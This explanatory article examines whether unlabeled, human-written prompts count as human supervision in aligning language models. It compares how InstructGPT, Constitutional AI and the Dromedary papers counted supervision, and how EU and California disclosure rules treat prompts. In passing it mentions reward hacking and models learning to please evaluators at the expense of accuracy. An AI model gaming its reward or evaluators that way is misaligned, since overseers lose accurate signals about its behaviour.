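# Do unlabeled user prompts count as human supervision when language models are aligned?

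## Prompts, responses and labels in the training of an assistant

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as language models that only predict text. Developers then train them to answer questions, follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Researchers call this further training alignment. People have traditionally supplied most of the material for it by writing example answers and comparing answers that a model gives. Since 2022, several research groups have used the models themselves to do much of that work, and they report how little human supervision their methods still need. They tend to count example answers, comparisons and written rules as supervision. It is less settled whether to count the questions and requests that the models answer during training, many of which people also wrote.

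### From base model to assistant

A base model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, is a language model trained only to predict text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT, in stages that much later work has followed or tried to shorten. They noted that predicting the next word of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions. GPT-3's customers had to work around this difference. In one typical case, a customer who wanted a baby name typed the start of a numbered list, with Alfred and Theo already on it, and let the model continue.

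A prompt is the text a user or annotator gives a model, and a response is the text that answers it. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of alignment, uses pairs of the two to adjust the model's parameters so that each response becomes more probable given its prompt. In *Vicuna* (2023), LMSYS, a group of university researchers, describes a chatbot whose training error was computed only from its own side of each conversation. The model read the users' messages but was not trained to reproduce them.

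The second stage produces a reward model, which is a model that scores responses. Annotators see several responses to the same prompt and rank them. Ouyang and colleagues showed between four and nine at a time, so one ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. If r(x, y) is the score for response y to prompt x, the reward model's estimate that a person would prefer response A to response B is

P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

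Equal scores give an estimate of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training raises the estimate for the choices people made. Each of these choices is a label, which is a judgment attached to a prompt or a response. A label can also be a correct answer to a question, and labels can come from people or machines.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The model receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores the response, and the procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. In its basic form the quantity to maximize, averaged over the prompts, is

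r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the same model as it stood after fine-tuning, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, because a model that pursues the score alone can drift towards responses that the reward model overrates.

The first stage of InstructGPT's training used 12,725 training prompts. Contractors wrote 11,295 of them, a count that includes variants the researchers made by recombining the examples inside some prompts. The second stage used 33,207, mostly from customers who tried earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website. The third used 31,144, all from customers, and Ouyang and colleagues describe this set as "without any human labels".

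At each stage a model can take over some of the pieces:

| Stage | Who may write the prompt | Who may write the response | Who may judge the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Annotator, user or model | Annotator or model | No judgment required |
| Training the reward model | Annotator, user or model | Usually a model | Annotator, or a model with written principles |
| Reinforcement learning | Annotator, user or model | The model in training | Reward model |

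Principles are general rules for good responses, and so far people have mostly written them. Unlike the other human contributions, a single principle can apply to any number of prompts. A model can write prompts as well, usually by imitating a small set of human-written seed prompts.

### One prompt, three treatments

Ouyang and colleagues give "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" as an example of what customers asked. A developer who wants a model to handle this request well can use it in several ways.

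A person can write the response. A contractor reads the prompt, guesses what the customer wanted, and writes five ideas. The contractor also decides, among other things, how long and how warm the answer should be and whether it should suggest changing jobs. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the guess about what the customer wanted may be wrong. They told contractors to infer the user's intention as best they could and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear.

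A person can also choose between two responses. The model writes two lists, and the contractor marks one as better without writing anything. The label records which list the contractor preferred, but not why. It also depends on who is judging. The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward model has to learn a general standard from thousands of such choices on different prompts.

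The remaining possibility is that the model answers the prompt and then judges its own answers under a written principle. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) developed this approach at the AI company Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*, but only for harmlessness. A model receives the conversation, two candidate responses marked (A) and (B), and a principle, such as choosing the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The probabilities it assigns to (A) and (B) become the label. For helpfulness, Bai and colleagues still relied on human comparisons, so a person would have compared the responses to the career prompt.

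*SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to helpfulness and honesty, so it also applies to the career prompt. The model writes two lists of ideas, then picks between them according to a principle, such as a requirement to be concise. The preference score is the difference between the log probabilities of the two possible answers, (A) and (B). Because models can favor an option for its position, the procedure repeats the comparison with the lists swapped and averages the results. The preferences then help to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, as before, but no person writes or reads any of the lists.

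Self-alignment is training a model on its own responses or judgments, usually under the guidance of written principles. It does not require comparisons. In another part of *Constitutional AI*, the model answers a request for help breaking into a neighbor's wifi, criticizes its answer as an invasion of privacy, and rewrites it as a refusal. The refusal then serves as the response for supervised fine-tuning. In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave a base model 16 principles and five worked examples and had it respond to new prompts. They then trained the base model on those responses with the principles and examples removed, so that it would behave the same way without them.

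When the model judges itself, the career prompt is unlabeled because it enters training without a human-written response or a human judgment of a response. A prompt still counts as unlabeled if a machine labels it or a person checks that it isn't spam. The career prompt's wording is the same in all three cases, so whether it is unlabeled depends on how developers use it. The missing response or reward must still come from a response source, which may be the model itself, another model or a reward model.

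Unlabeled prompts were used in alignment before self-alignment. The 31,144 customer prompts in InstructGPT's last stage fit the definition, although the reward model used there was trained on human judgments of responses to other prompts. Under self-alignment, more of the guidance has to come from the principles and the base model's existing knowledge.

### Where human prompts come from

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (*A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets*, 2025) cataloged 129 public collections of prompts and sorted them partly by whether people wrote the prompts, models generated them, or researchers derived them from existing datasets. The human-written prompts come from paid annotators, volunteers and people simply using a chatbot.

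OpenAI paid contractors to write the first prompts for InstructGPT because customers rarely typed instructions into a model that could not follow them. Some contractors invented arbitrary tasks, and others worked from the uses that companies had described when they applied for access. Once a first version of InstructGPT could follow instructions, customers' own prompts replaced most of the commissioned ones. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers for a narrower kind of prompt, meant to bait a model into saying something harmful.

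Employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly, a set of about 15,000 prompt-and-response pairs. Willison notes in *Free Dolly* that the company released it under an open license. In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), the company's chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, described the writers as close to 5,000 people in 40 countries, mostly male, with very few doctors or musicians.

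OpenAssistant is a collection of 161,443 messages in 35 languages from more than 13,500 volunteers, who played both user and assistant. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that writing opening prompts was so popular that the project needed a lottery to decide which prompts would receive replies. Writing as the assistant took more work than writing prompts, often including some research, and earned more points on the project's leaderboard. At release, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations consisted of a single prompt still waiting in the lottery.

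The largest collections of prompts come from people who were seeking answers rather than writing training data on request. ShareGPT was a website where users could share their ChatGPT conversations, and LMSYS gathered about 70,000 of them to train Vicuna. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected from about 210,000 IP addresses on a free website between April and August 2023. WildChat began as roughly a million conversations with ChatGPT from users who received free access in exchange for agreeing to have their chats collected.

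Developers can discard the responses that come with these conversations. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) call "the prompts alone" highly valuable, since other models can regenerate the responses. In *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) kept the opening message of each non-toxic conversation in LMSYS-Chat-1M, removed duplicates, and had newer models answer the remaining 453,889 prompts.

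Collections also differ in their prompt distribution, or which kinds of prompts occur and how often. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) classified a sample of their data and found that about 62% of English conversations opened with a request for help with writing, and under 7% with one about code. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, most questions concern coding and software. The two teams sorted their prompts by different methods, so the figures are only loosely comparable. The settings also differed. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions, in which visitors probe and compare models, and finds that they contain many adversarial and explicit prompts early on.

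People did not necessarily write every prompt in a "human" collection. Zheng and colleagues found clusters of near-identical prompts that scripts may have submitted. OpenAssistant includes 8,576 synthetic messages, and its organizers suspect that some volunteers automated their contributions. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations towards the end of the period covered by a much larger, later release of WildChat, and treats part of the traffic as something other than conversation. Counts of human-written prompts from these sources are therefore estimates.

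### Why authors count supervision

A supervision count is a paper's stated total of the human input its method needed. Cost is the most obvious reason to publish one. Kilcher and colleagues call high-quality human feedback expensive to create, and developers may have to pay for new labels when they change what they want from a model, whereas Bai and colleagues could rewrite a principle. Prompts have a different cost, that of running a model for the users who write them. LMSYS did not pay its visitors but ran dozens of high-end processors to serve them, and the WildChat team had to suspend its GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 because it lacked the budget.

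The amount of human data also affects whether others can inspect or repeat the work. Companies often keep their human feedback private. Bai and colleagues argue that even when companies publish it, nobody can grasp the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels, whereas anyone can read a short list of principles. But other researchers can't repeat the training from the principles alone if they don't have the prompts. Zheng and colleagues observe that commercial vendors hold vast numbers of user queries and tend not to release them.

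The more ambitious reason for using few human labels is that people may be unable to judge what future models produce. In the SALMON paper, Sun and colleagues object that the usual training assumes people can always demonstrate or evaluate the task. Future models may take on work that people can't evaluate, and may then learn to please their evaluators at the expense of accuracy. A method that needs few human labels might still work where those labels would be unreliable. Bai and colleagues share the concern, but their stated long-term aim is to make human supervision as effective as possible, not to remove it. Prompts differ from labels here because a person can ask for a proof without being able to check it.

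Whether unlabeled prompts count as human supervision is harder to settle than the published totals suggest. Sun and colleagues report using fewer than 300 lines of human annotation for their first assistant, Dromedary, and they present SALMON, the method behind its successor, as a way to align a base model with minimal human supervision. The successor trained on more than 100,000 prompts from ShareGPT, Dolly and OpenAssistant, which the *SALMON* paper calls unlabeled. One could see those prompts as raw material, like the web pages a base model learns from, which people also wrote and these totals also omit, or equally as part of what people told the model about its job. Few authors have argued directly for either view, so readers have to infer most authors' positions from how they count supervision.

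## How published counts have treated unlabeled prompts

In May and October 2023, the same eight researchers published supervision counts for two assistants, Dromedary and Dromedary-2. They included human-written prompts in the first count but left about 150,000 prompts out of the second. They did not present this as a change of policy, but their tables and descriptions of the training data show it. The assistants are long out of date, but the counts are still worth checking because the researchers published enough detail to show what a small total can leave out.

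### Dromedary's seed prompts

Sun and colleagues say the "fewer than 300 lines" used to align Dromedary consist of 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and five worked examples. Nine in ten of these 216 items are prompts.

Self-Instruct, an earlier method for generating prompts, supplied 175 of the seeds. The researchers wrote the other 20 to describe kinds of question that a model may get wrong or be unable to answer from its training, such as those about future events or those that require legal expertise. The base model suggested topics (such as water) for each kind, then wrote questions of that kind about those topics.

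From these seeds the model generated 267,597 general prompts and 99,121 more difficult ones, or about 1,900 prompts per seed. It then answered them under the 16 principles. After the researchers filtered out poor responses, 258,878 prompt-response pairs remained for the first round of training. A version of the model instructed to write at length then answered the prompts again, and the researchers trained the final Dromedary on 358,777 of these longer responses.

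Sun and colleagues counted the seeds but not the prompts that the model generated from them, which is consistent if the aim is to count human writing. They called the whole total "human annotations", so they evidently did not think a prompt needed a response or a judgment to count as one. A strict reader could call the 175 older seeds labeled, because Sun and colleagues described Self-Instruct in their later paper as working from pairs of queries and responses. But they counted the other 20 the same way, and those were only descriptions of questions to ask.

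The total leaves out one set of ready-made responses, 910 question-and-answer pairs adapted from the Vicuna project. The researchers added these pairs to help Dromedary identify itself correctly and called them dummy data. The pairs probably had little effect beyond what Dromedary said about itself, but they outnumber the items in the official count by about four to one.

### Where InstructGPT's 77,000 annotations come from

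Sun and colleagues compared Dromedary with other assistants in a table of "total annotations" and their sources. They gave InstructGPT 77K annotations from "Users & Annotators", without a breakdown. The figure matches the sum of the training prompts that Ouyang and colleagues reported for InstructGPT's three stages:

12,725 + 33,207 + 31,144 = 77,076.

Only the third set, the prompts for reinforcement learning, had no human labels. Without it, the total would be 45,932, which rounds to 46K.

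We can only infer that Sun and colleagues did this sum, but other ways of counting fit badly. Adding the prompts that OpenAI held back to check the model's progress raises the total to 112,801, and counting every pair of ranked responses gives at least 199,000 from the second stage alone. The table's list of sources also supports the inference. OpenAI's contractors wrote and ranked the responses, while its customers supplied only prompts, so "users" belong among the sources of annotation only if writing a prompt is a form of annotation. Sun and colleagues also wrote that earlier systems such as InstructGPT had needed at least 50,000 annotations from humans or from a teacher, meaning another model whose responses a new model copies. In a count of training prompts, InstructGPT reaches 50,000 only if the unlabeled ones are included.

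On this reading, most of InstructGPT's annotations began as customers' requests. Customers wrote 59,158 of the 77,076 prompts, and contractors wrote the other 17,918. Whenever customers switched to an InstructGPT model on OpenAI's test page, they saw a notice that the company might train later models on their prompts. Contractors wrote or ranked responses to 28,014 of the customers' prompts. OpenAI used the other 31,144 in reinforcement learning without labels.

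The total of 77,076 is a crude measure of human effort. A prompt that a customer typed in a few seconds counts as much as one for which a contractor carefully ranked nine responses. Ouyang and colleagues drew the three sets from one pool, so the total may also count some prompts twice. It also leaves out the work of choosing prompts. OpenAI removed near-duplicates that began with the same long passage, accepted at most about 200 prompts from each organization, and screened the training prompts for personal information. The average customer ended up supplying only six of the reinforcement-learning prompts. People had to decide on these rules, which stopped a few heavy users from dominating the prompts the model practiced on.

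### Dromedary-2's missing prompts

For Dromedary-2, Sun and colleagues counted six worked examples and 31 principles as human supervision. Seventeen of the principles guided the model's responses in the first stage of training, and the other 14 were for SALMON, the reward-model method that followed. The researchers took prompts from existing collections, most of which people had written, instead of generating them from seeds as they had before.

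Two of the collections are of a different kind from the chat data described earlier. OpenOrca draws on older research datasets, which their compilers had turned into instructions for a language model. MATH is a set of mathematics problems, and the researchers added it only for reinforcement learning, to improve the model's mathematics. Three of the five had already appeared in the Dromedary paper's table, as the training data of rival assistants:

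| Collection | Prompts used for Dromedary-2 | How the Dromedary paper counted the same source |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 90,000 | 70K annotations, from users and ChatGPT (for Vicuna) |
| Dolly | 10,000 | 15K annotations, from annotators (for Dolly-V2) |
| OpenAssistant | 10,000 | 161K annotations, from annotators |
| OpenOrca | 40,000 | Not listed |
| MATH | 7,500 | Not listed |

In May, the ShareGPT conversations used to train Vicuna counted as 70,000 annotations, but in October, the 90,000 prompts that Dromedary-2's developers took from the same website counted as none. The uses differ in that Vicuna learned to reproduce ChatGPT's responses, whereas Dromedary-2's developers discarded the responses and kept only the first message of each conversation. Dropping later messages made the prompts cleaner in one respect, because a user's second message may judge the first answer, and such a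 judgment is close to a label. But the earlier table named users as a source alongside ChatGPT, and users contributed mainly prompts to those conversations.

The comparison table also changed, and the October version had one column for demonstrations and one for preferences, but none for prompts alone. InstructGPT's entry became 12,725 demonstrations and 33,207 preferences, and no longer included the 31,144 reinforcement-learning prompts. OpenAssistant's entry fell from 161K to 69,614 demonstrations and 39,670 preferences. The whole collection has 161,443 messages, so the roughly 92,000 not counted as demonstrations are very probably the messages that volunteers wrote while playing the user. If so, the same revision removed prompts from both entries.

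The new table is defensible as a count of labels alone, because it treats every assistant the same way. For LLaMA-2-Chat, Meta's assistant, Sun and colleagues list 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 preferences but none of the unlabeled prompts it may have used. Dromedary-2 scored slightly higher than LLaMA-2-Chat on a chatbot test graded by GPT-4, at 7.4 against 6.9 out of 10, which is striking for a model with so few demonstrations, however prompts are counted. In one passage, Sun and colleagues limit the claim of six examples to "human demonstration annotations". Elsewhere they write more broadly of minimal human supervision that uses only a small set of principles, and readers are more likely to remember this broader claim.

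Leaving out prompts also affects the assistants unequally. It cuts InstructGPT's earlier total by about 40%, but it removes almost everything that people wrote for the main stages of Dromedary-2's training. The counting rule therefore changes which assistant appears to have needed less from people. Under the rule that seems to have been used for the 77K figure, Dromedary-2 used about 157,500 items, roughly twice as many as InstructGPT. If only demonstrations and preferences are counted, Dromedary-2 used six and InstructGPT used 45,932.

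The zero in Dromedary-2's column for preferences leaves out 160,000 human preferences published by Anthropic. The researchers trained the reward model on these, and on 160,000 preferences from a Stanford collection that they describe as synthetic, before training it on preferences that the language model itself had produced. They did this to help the reward model generalize and to prevent reward hacking, or drift towards responses that the reward model overrates. The Anthropic preferences are labels in the ordinary sense, so they count as human supervision whether or not unlabeled prompts do.

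The zero for Dromedary-2 makes most sense as a statement that the project commissioned no new preferences. On that reading, it reflects what the project cost, not how much human judgment shaped the assistant. The zero could be defended on the grounds that nobody collected the preferences it reused for Dromedary-2, but the same paper counts 70,000 conversations for Vicuna, whose developers had also reused them.

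Some human work on Dromedary-2 was too informal to count easily. During early experiments, Sun and colleagues read the model's responses and noticed that it tended to give vague advice, praise its own answers and add unrequested lessons. They wrote a principle against each tendency. A supervision count can include these principles, but not the reading that showed the researchers which ones to write. That reading also depended on prompts, since the researchers could discover these tendencies only by seeing how the model responded to particular requests.

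The researchers also used their knowledge of each prompt's type to help set the standard for judging the response. For each prompt in reinforcement learning, they drew three principles at random for the reward model to apply. They made a principle about consistent reasoning more likely to be drawn for reasoning problems, and an ethical principle more likely for red-teaming prompts, which are meant to provoke a model into harmful behavior. No person judged the responses themselves.

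### What Constitutional AI did without

The difference between needing few labels and needing little supervision already appears in *Constitutional AI*, which came out the year before either Dromedary model. Bai and colleagues wrote that they had trained a harmless assistant "without any human labels identifying harmful outputs", and their method supports that specific claim. They also wrote that a list of principles provided "the only human oversight", and later that human supervision would come entirely from the principles and a small number of examples. These last two statements are true only if the prompts do not count as oversight or supervision.

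Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 prompts for red teaming, and a model generated another 140,335 by imitating examples. For helpfulness, Bai and colleagues used 135,296 human-written prompts and the same number of human comparisons between responses. They called the resulting reward model a hybrid of human and AI judgment, and the comparisons do not contradict a claim that was limited to harmlessness. The 42,496 red-teaming prompts are harder to reconcile with that claim, because they belong to the part of training that was supposed to rely on principles alone.

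Their count treated each turn a person took in a conversation as a separate prompt, so a crowdworker who sent four messages could contribute four prompts. The Dromedary-2 researchers would have kept only the first. Ranking the two assistants by the number of prompts people wrote for them therefore requires first deciding what counts as a prompt.

The set a prompt came from also determined how the model handled it. The model answered each red-team prompt, then criticized and revised its answer four times under randomly chosen principles. It answered each helpfulness prompt twice, with no revision. Nobody judged the individual responses, and the model did not decide which prompts called for caution. By agreeing to write something that might provoke a harmful answer, a crowdworker had in effect sorted the prompt, without labeling it, into the group to which the harmlessness principles should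 apply.

For reinforcement learning, Bai and colleagues added another 491,142 generated red-team prompts and 474,300 generated helpfulness prompts. This brought the total to 1,283,569 prompts. People had written about 14% of these, and about 6% of the red-team prompts. Generating prompts lowers the share that people write, and methods that generate all their prompts lower it further. But if the generated prompts imitate human ones, as the generated red-team prompts in the first stage did, the share is a poor measure of what a method needs from people.

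In their later paper, Sun and colleagues raised a different objection to the method. They pointed out that assistants trained with AI feedback usually start from a model that has already learned from human preferences, and so inherit its dependence on them. They had made the same argument in the Dromedary paper about Vicuna and Alpaca, which learned from the responses of OpenAI's models. The objection is fair, since a count that starts at the last stage of training can leave out any amount of earlier work. But it also applies to Dromedary-2, whose reward model inherited something from Anthropic's 160,000 preferences. Prompts raise a weaker form of the problem, because it is hard to say how much a model inherits from a question once the answer has been removed.

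### What the disclosure rules require

The European Union and California now legally require developers of commercial assistants to describe their training data. These descriptions are a second kind of published account, but neither set of rules requires developers to state how many prompts people wrote.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they must complete, which covers every stage of training, including alignment. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market.

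The form has a separate section for user data. Providers must answer yes or no when asked whether they trained the model on data from people's interactions with it. The Commission gives "user input and prompts" as an example of such data. A similar question covers the provider's other products. If the answer is yes, the provider describes the products and ticks the types of media involved, such as text or images. Human labels go in the section for sources that fit no other category, which includes datasets that the provider hired people to label. The synthetic data section covers responses or judgments that a provider obtains from another AI model to align its own model.

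The EU form lists user prompts separately from human labels, but its categories depend on how the provider obtained the data, not on whether anyone judged a response. Prompts that contractors write to order would probably go in the same catch-all section as the labels. Prompts from a published collection count as a public dataset, which the provider has to name only if it exceeds 3% of the public data of its type. If these rules had applied to Dromedary-2, its developers could have answered no to both questions about user data, because its 90,000 ShareGPT prompts came from another company's users through a public download.

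In the completed form *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), OpenAI answered no to the question about interactions with the model itself and yes to the question about its other products, naming ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. This is probably because nobody could use GPT-5.2 before OpenAI had trained it, whereas people had been using earlier models through ChatGPT for years. Someone who read only the first answer, the one that mentions prompts, might conclude that users' prompts had no part in the training. The second answer covers whole interactions, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI used the prompts alone, the prompts with ChatGPT's responses, or conversations that users had rated.

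The form also doesn't show how much user data there was. The Commission requires only a broad range for the total amount of text, measured in tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). GPT-5.2 is in the highest range, above 10 trillion. InstructGPT's 31,144 reinforcement-learning prompts averaged 166 tokens each, or about 5.2 million in total, roughly one two-millionth of 10 trillion. A token total is a sensible measure of the web pages that a base model learns from, but the prompts and most of the labels used in alignment would be too small a part of it to notice.

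California's AB 2013 has required developers to post documentation of their training data since 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, an unofficial copy in an online archive, lists twelve items for the documentation, including the sources of the datasets, the number of data points (a general range is enough) and whether the datasets contain personal information. None specifically concerns user prompts. The law defines training to include fine-tuning, so prompts used in alignment should be covered, but developers can report them together with their other training data. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* reproduces an amended version of the section from 2025, with the same twelve items.

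California requires developers to describe the types of data points in their datasets, and the requirement differs for labeled and unlabeled data. Developers must describe the types of labels if a dataset has them, and the data's "general characteristics" if it doesn't. They therefore have to describe a collection of unlabeled prompts too. As written, this rule comes closer than the EU's form to distinguishing prompts from labels, though it requires little detail about either.

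OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* refers briefly to information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". This phrase groups together a customer's question, a contractor's ranking and a researcher's example answer. The only size OpenAI gives is trillions of tokens for all its data.

These rules serve purposes other than measuring supervision. Among those the rules could help, the European Commission mentions copyright holders, researchers, and people whose personal data a provider may have used. It also suggests that users may be better able to avoid becoming locked in to a company's products if they know the company has trained on data from those products. For such purposes, whose text a developer used matters more than what the text taught the model. This information can be hard to assemble. *User Privacy and Large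 Language Models*, a 2025 study of six developers' policies, found that all six relied on multiple documents beyond their main privacy policies to govern the use of people's chats.

Anthropic, which still trains its Claude models with written principles, is the most direct successor to the early cases. *How do you use personal data in model training* gives examples of these principles, including one that favors the response that best respects everyone's privacy. The company also says that, with users' permission, it uses their chats to improve Claude after separating them from the users' identities. Principles and conversations thus both contribute to the assistant, as they did in 2022, but many of the conversations now come from ordinary users rather than crowdworkers.

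Anthropic's *Model training notice* lists three ways a user's inputs and Claude's outputs can enter training. The user may submit them as feedback, Anthropic may have flagged them for breaking its usage policy, or the user may have agreed to their use. A person or system has usually judged the exchange in the first two cases, but the prompt may have no such judgment attached in the third. The notice puts all three under one heading, so a count of user conversations based on that heading would mix labeled prompts with unlabeled ones.

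## Which meanings of "supervision" include a bare prompt

The 90,000 ShareGPT prompts behind Dromedary-2 can count as a large amount of human supervision or none, depending on the definition. "Supervision" can mean the labor people put in, the judgments they make, the information they provide, the control they have over the result, or the help a method can't work without. A bare prompt, with no response or judgment attached, counts under only some of these meanings. The answer also depends on whether a paid annotator, an ordinary user or a machine wrote the prompt.

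### Five tests

If supervision means human labor, a prompt counts when a person put effort into writing it. Prompts written by paid annotators count, and so do prompts from user chat logs, even though the users wrote them only to get answers. Machine-written prompts usually involve a little human labor too, because someone usually wrote the seed prompts or instructions used to generate them.

Judgment is a narrower standard, which requires a person to have evaluated a model's output or demonstrated a good one. A bare prompt includes neither an evaluation nor a demonstration, regardless of who wrote it. Some prompts do contain one, such as a complaint about an earlier answer or worked examples for the model to imitate. Developers also judge prompts when they decide which to keep, but this doesn't meet the standard because they are evaluating inputs rather than outputs.

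Supervision can also mean information about the wanted behavior. In this sense, prompts count as supervision if reading them would make someone who already knows the base model and the written principles less uncertain about what the assistant should do. Human prompts easily meet this test in one respect, because they show what people want help with. It is harder to say how much they show about what a good answer looks like, and that is partly a mathematical question. A machine-written prompt can provide only information that was already in its seeds, its instructions and the model that generated it.

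Under the control test, prompts count as supervision if different prompts would have produced a different model. The test is more useful if the difference has to be one that a developer could aim for, since even shuffling the training data changes a model slightly, and nobody would call that supervision. Sun and colleagues evidently expected the mathematics problems in Dromedary-2's training to make such a difference. Yet they also wrote that the model's behavior, especially during reinforcement learning, was "fully controlled by human-defined principles". That claim is hard to reconcile with their expectation if "fully" is meant literally.

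A method depends on a prompt if it couldn't run without it. Self-alignment needs prompts, because the model must have something to respond to, but people may not need to write them. Machines can write them instead, as they mostly did for the first Dromedary. But machine-written prompts may work less well, or come from a model that itself learned from human prompts. Dependence also isn't enough to make something supervision, since every method depends on electricity, which isn't supervision.

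| Meaning | Paid annotator's prompt | Logged user's prompt | Machine-written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | Counts | Counts, though the user was not working for the developer | Doesn't count, apart from seeds and instructions |
| Judgment | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Information | Counts, but the amount is uncertain | Counts, but the amount is uncertain | Counts only for what its sources contained |
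| Control | Needs experiments | Needs experiments | Needs experiments, and a person must have influenced what the machine wrote |
| Dependence | Needs experiments with substitutes | Needs experiments with substitutes | Needs experiments with substitutes |

The annotator's and the user's prompts both count as supervision if the word means human labor, but neither counts if it means human judgment of outputs. No experiment is needed to settle these two cases. The other meanings require evidence about what effect prompts have.

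Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small base model from Meta, on 49,052 human prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and separately on the same number of machine-written prompts. The same larger model had answered both sets. On a conversation test graded by GPT-4, the model trained on human prompts scored 6.20 out of 10, and the one trained on machine-written prompts scored 5.61. This result is relevant to control because the choice of prompts affected the score, and to dependence because the method still worked without human prompts, though less well. The comparison may have favored the human prompts, because Ma and colleagues used an automatic score to pick the best 49,052 of about 453,000 pairs. The machine-written prompts also came from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, so they may depend indirectly on earlier human prompts.

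### The case for leaving prompts out

Developers of popular assistants rarely run short of prompts. Users write millions of them for their own purposes, and developers may be able to download published collections for free. But developers lack human judgments of responses, which are expensive to collect and, as Sun and colleagues point out, go out of date. As a model learns, its responses become less like those that annotators compared, so the reward model scores them less accurately. Anthropic found that it had to update its reward models and assistants weekly, and Meta collected new preferences every week for LLaMA-2-Chat.

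Prompts stay useful longer than responses do. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on LMSYS prompts from 2023, it scored 4.15 with the best of the original responses and 6.82 with new responses from a stronger model. This gain of 2.67 points is more than four times the difference between human and machine-written prompts in the matched comparison. The two figures are only loosely comparable, since the original responses came from much weaker chatbots while the machine-written prompts were already good. Still, a developer with a limited budget would have gained more by improving the responses than by improving the prompts.

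Ordinary usage in machine learning also favors leaving prompts out. Supervised learning means learning from inputs paired with the right outputs, and inputs alone are unlabeled data. Even *Position* (Lao, 2026), which argues against treating missing labels as missing supervision, accepts the usual definition of unsupervised learning.

If every human contribution counts as supervision, all methods are heavily supervised, because people wrote the web pages that the base model learned from, designed the training procedure and chose its settings. Counting supervision would then no longer help distinguish one method from another.

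### The case for counting them

Being cheap and easy to get is not a good reason to exclude prompts from supervision, because it would also exclude existing translations. *A Call for More Rigor in Unsupervised Cross-lingual Learning* (Artetxe, Ruder and colleagues, 2020) mentions a collection of Bible translations that covers 837 language varieties. A researcher can use it without paying a translator, but translation researchers still count matching sentences in two languages as supervision.

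Lao, a computer scientist at Louisiana State University, makes the fullest recent case for counting inputs as supervision, though the case concerns images rather than prompts. Photographers choose to put an object in the middle of a photograph, and other people choose to include that photograph in a dataset. An image search for "tiger" mostly returns tigers in standard poses, and a search for "cup" often returns cups with the handle on the right. A model can learn these preferences without seeing a label. Researchers who call the model unsupervised may credit their algorithm with abilities that came from the choice of pictures. Developers of an assistant may similarly credit a list of principles with abilities that came partly from the prompts.

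Lao also considers the objection that the distinction is merely verbal because every learning system involves human choices. Lao agrees that learning without assumptions is impossible but sees this as a reason to state the assumptions. This is a convincing argument for describing inputs, but not for adding them to a total, which Lao doesn't propose. Lao instead offers a six-item checklist, which includes entries for the sources of the data, the rules for filtering it and any previously trained models that a method relies on.

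A count of the human supervision behind an assistant can reasonably leave out the human-written web pages used to train its base model. Every base model is trained on such pages, so they largely cancel out when comparing two ways of turning similar base models into assistants. Leaving them out doesn't require leaving out the prompts, because the developers of each method chose the prompts for that method.

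### Whether supervision requires an intention to teach

Training on a prompt has the same effect whether a paid annotator or a chatbot user wrote it. But the annotator usually knows that the prompt will help to train a model, while a user who asks for career advice is probably thinking about their career. On one natural view, a supervisor has to mean to guide, so the annotator supervises and the user doesn't, even if both type the same sentence.

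Researchers count labels as supervision even when the people who wrote them didn't intend to train a model. People caption photographs on the web to inform readers, yet *DINOv3* (2025), a paper on an image model from Meta, follows common usage in calling models that learn from such captions "weakly-supervised". If a caption can be supervision without its writer intending it, the same should be possible for a prompt.

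The developer's intentions are more informative. Developers who add mathematics problems to improve a model's mathematics intend to teach it something, using material supplied by the people who wrote the problems. Developers can have the same intention when they use machine-written prompts. A machine wrote the first Dromedary's difficult questions, but the researchers had decided which kinds the model should practice. Under the control test, such a prompt could count for more than a human-written prompt that a developer collected at random.

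### Held-out examples in few-shot learning

Researchers have argued before about whether a method needed as little human help as its name implied. Few-shot learning means learning a task from a handful of labeled examples. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, argued that many few-shot results depended on additional labeled examples. A language model's accuracy can vary greatly with the wording of a task, so researchers had tried several wordings on a large set of held-out labeled examples and kept the best, but reported only the few examples that the model had learned from.

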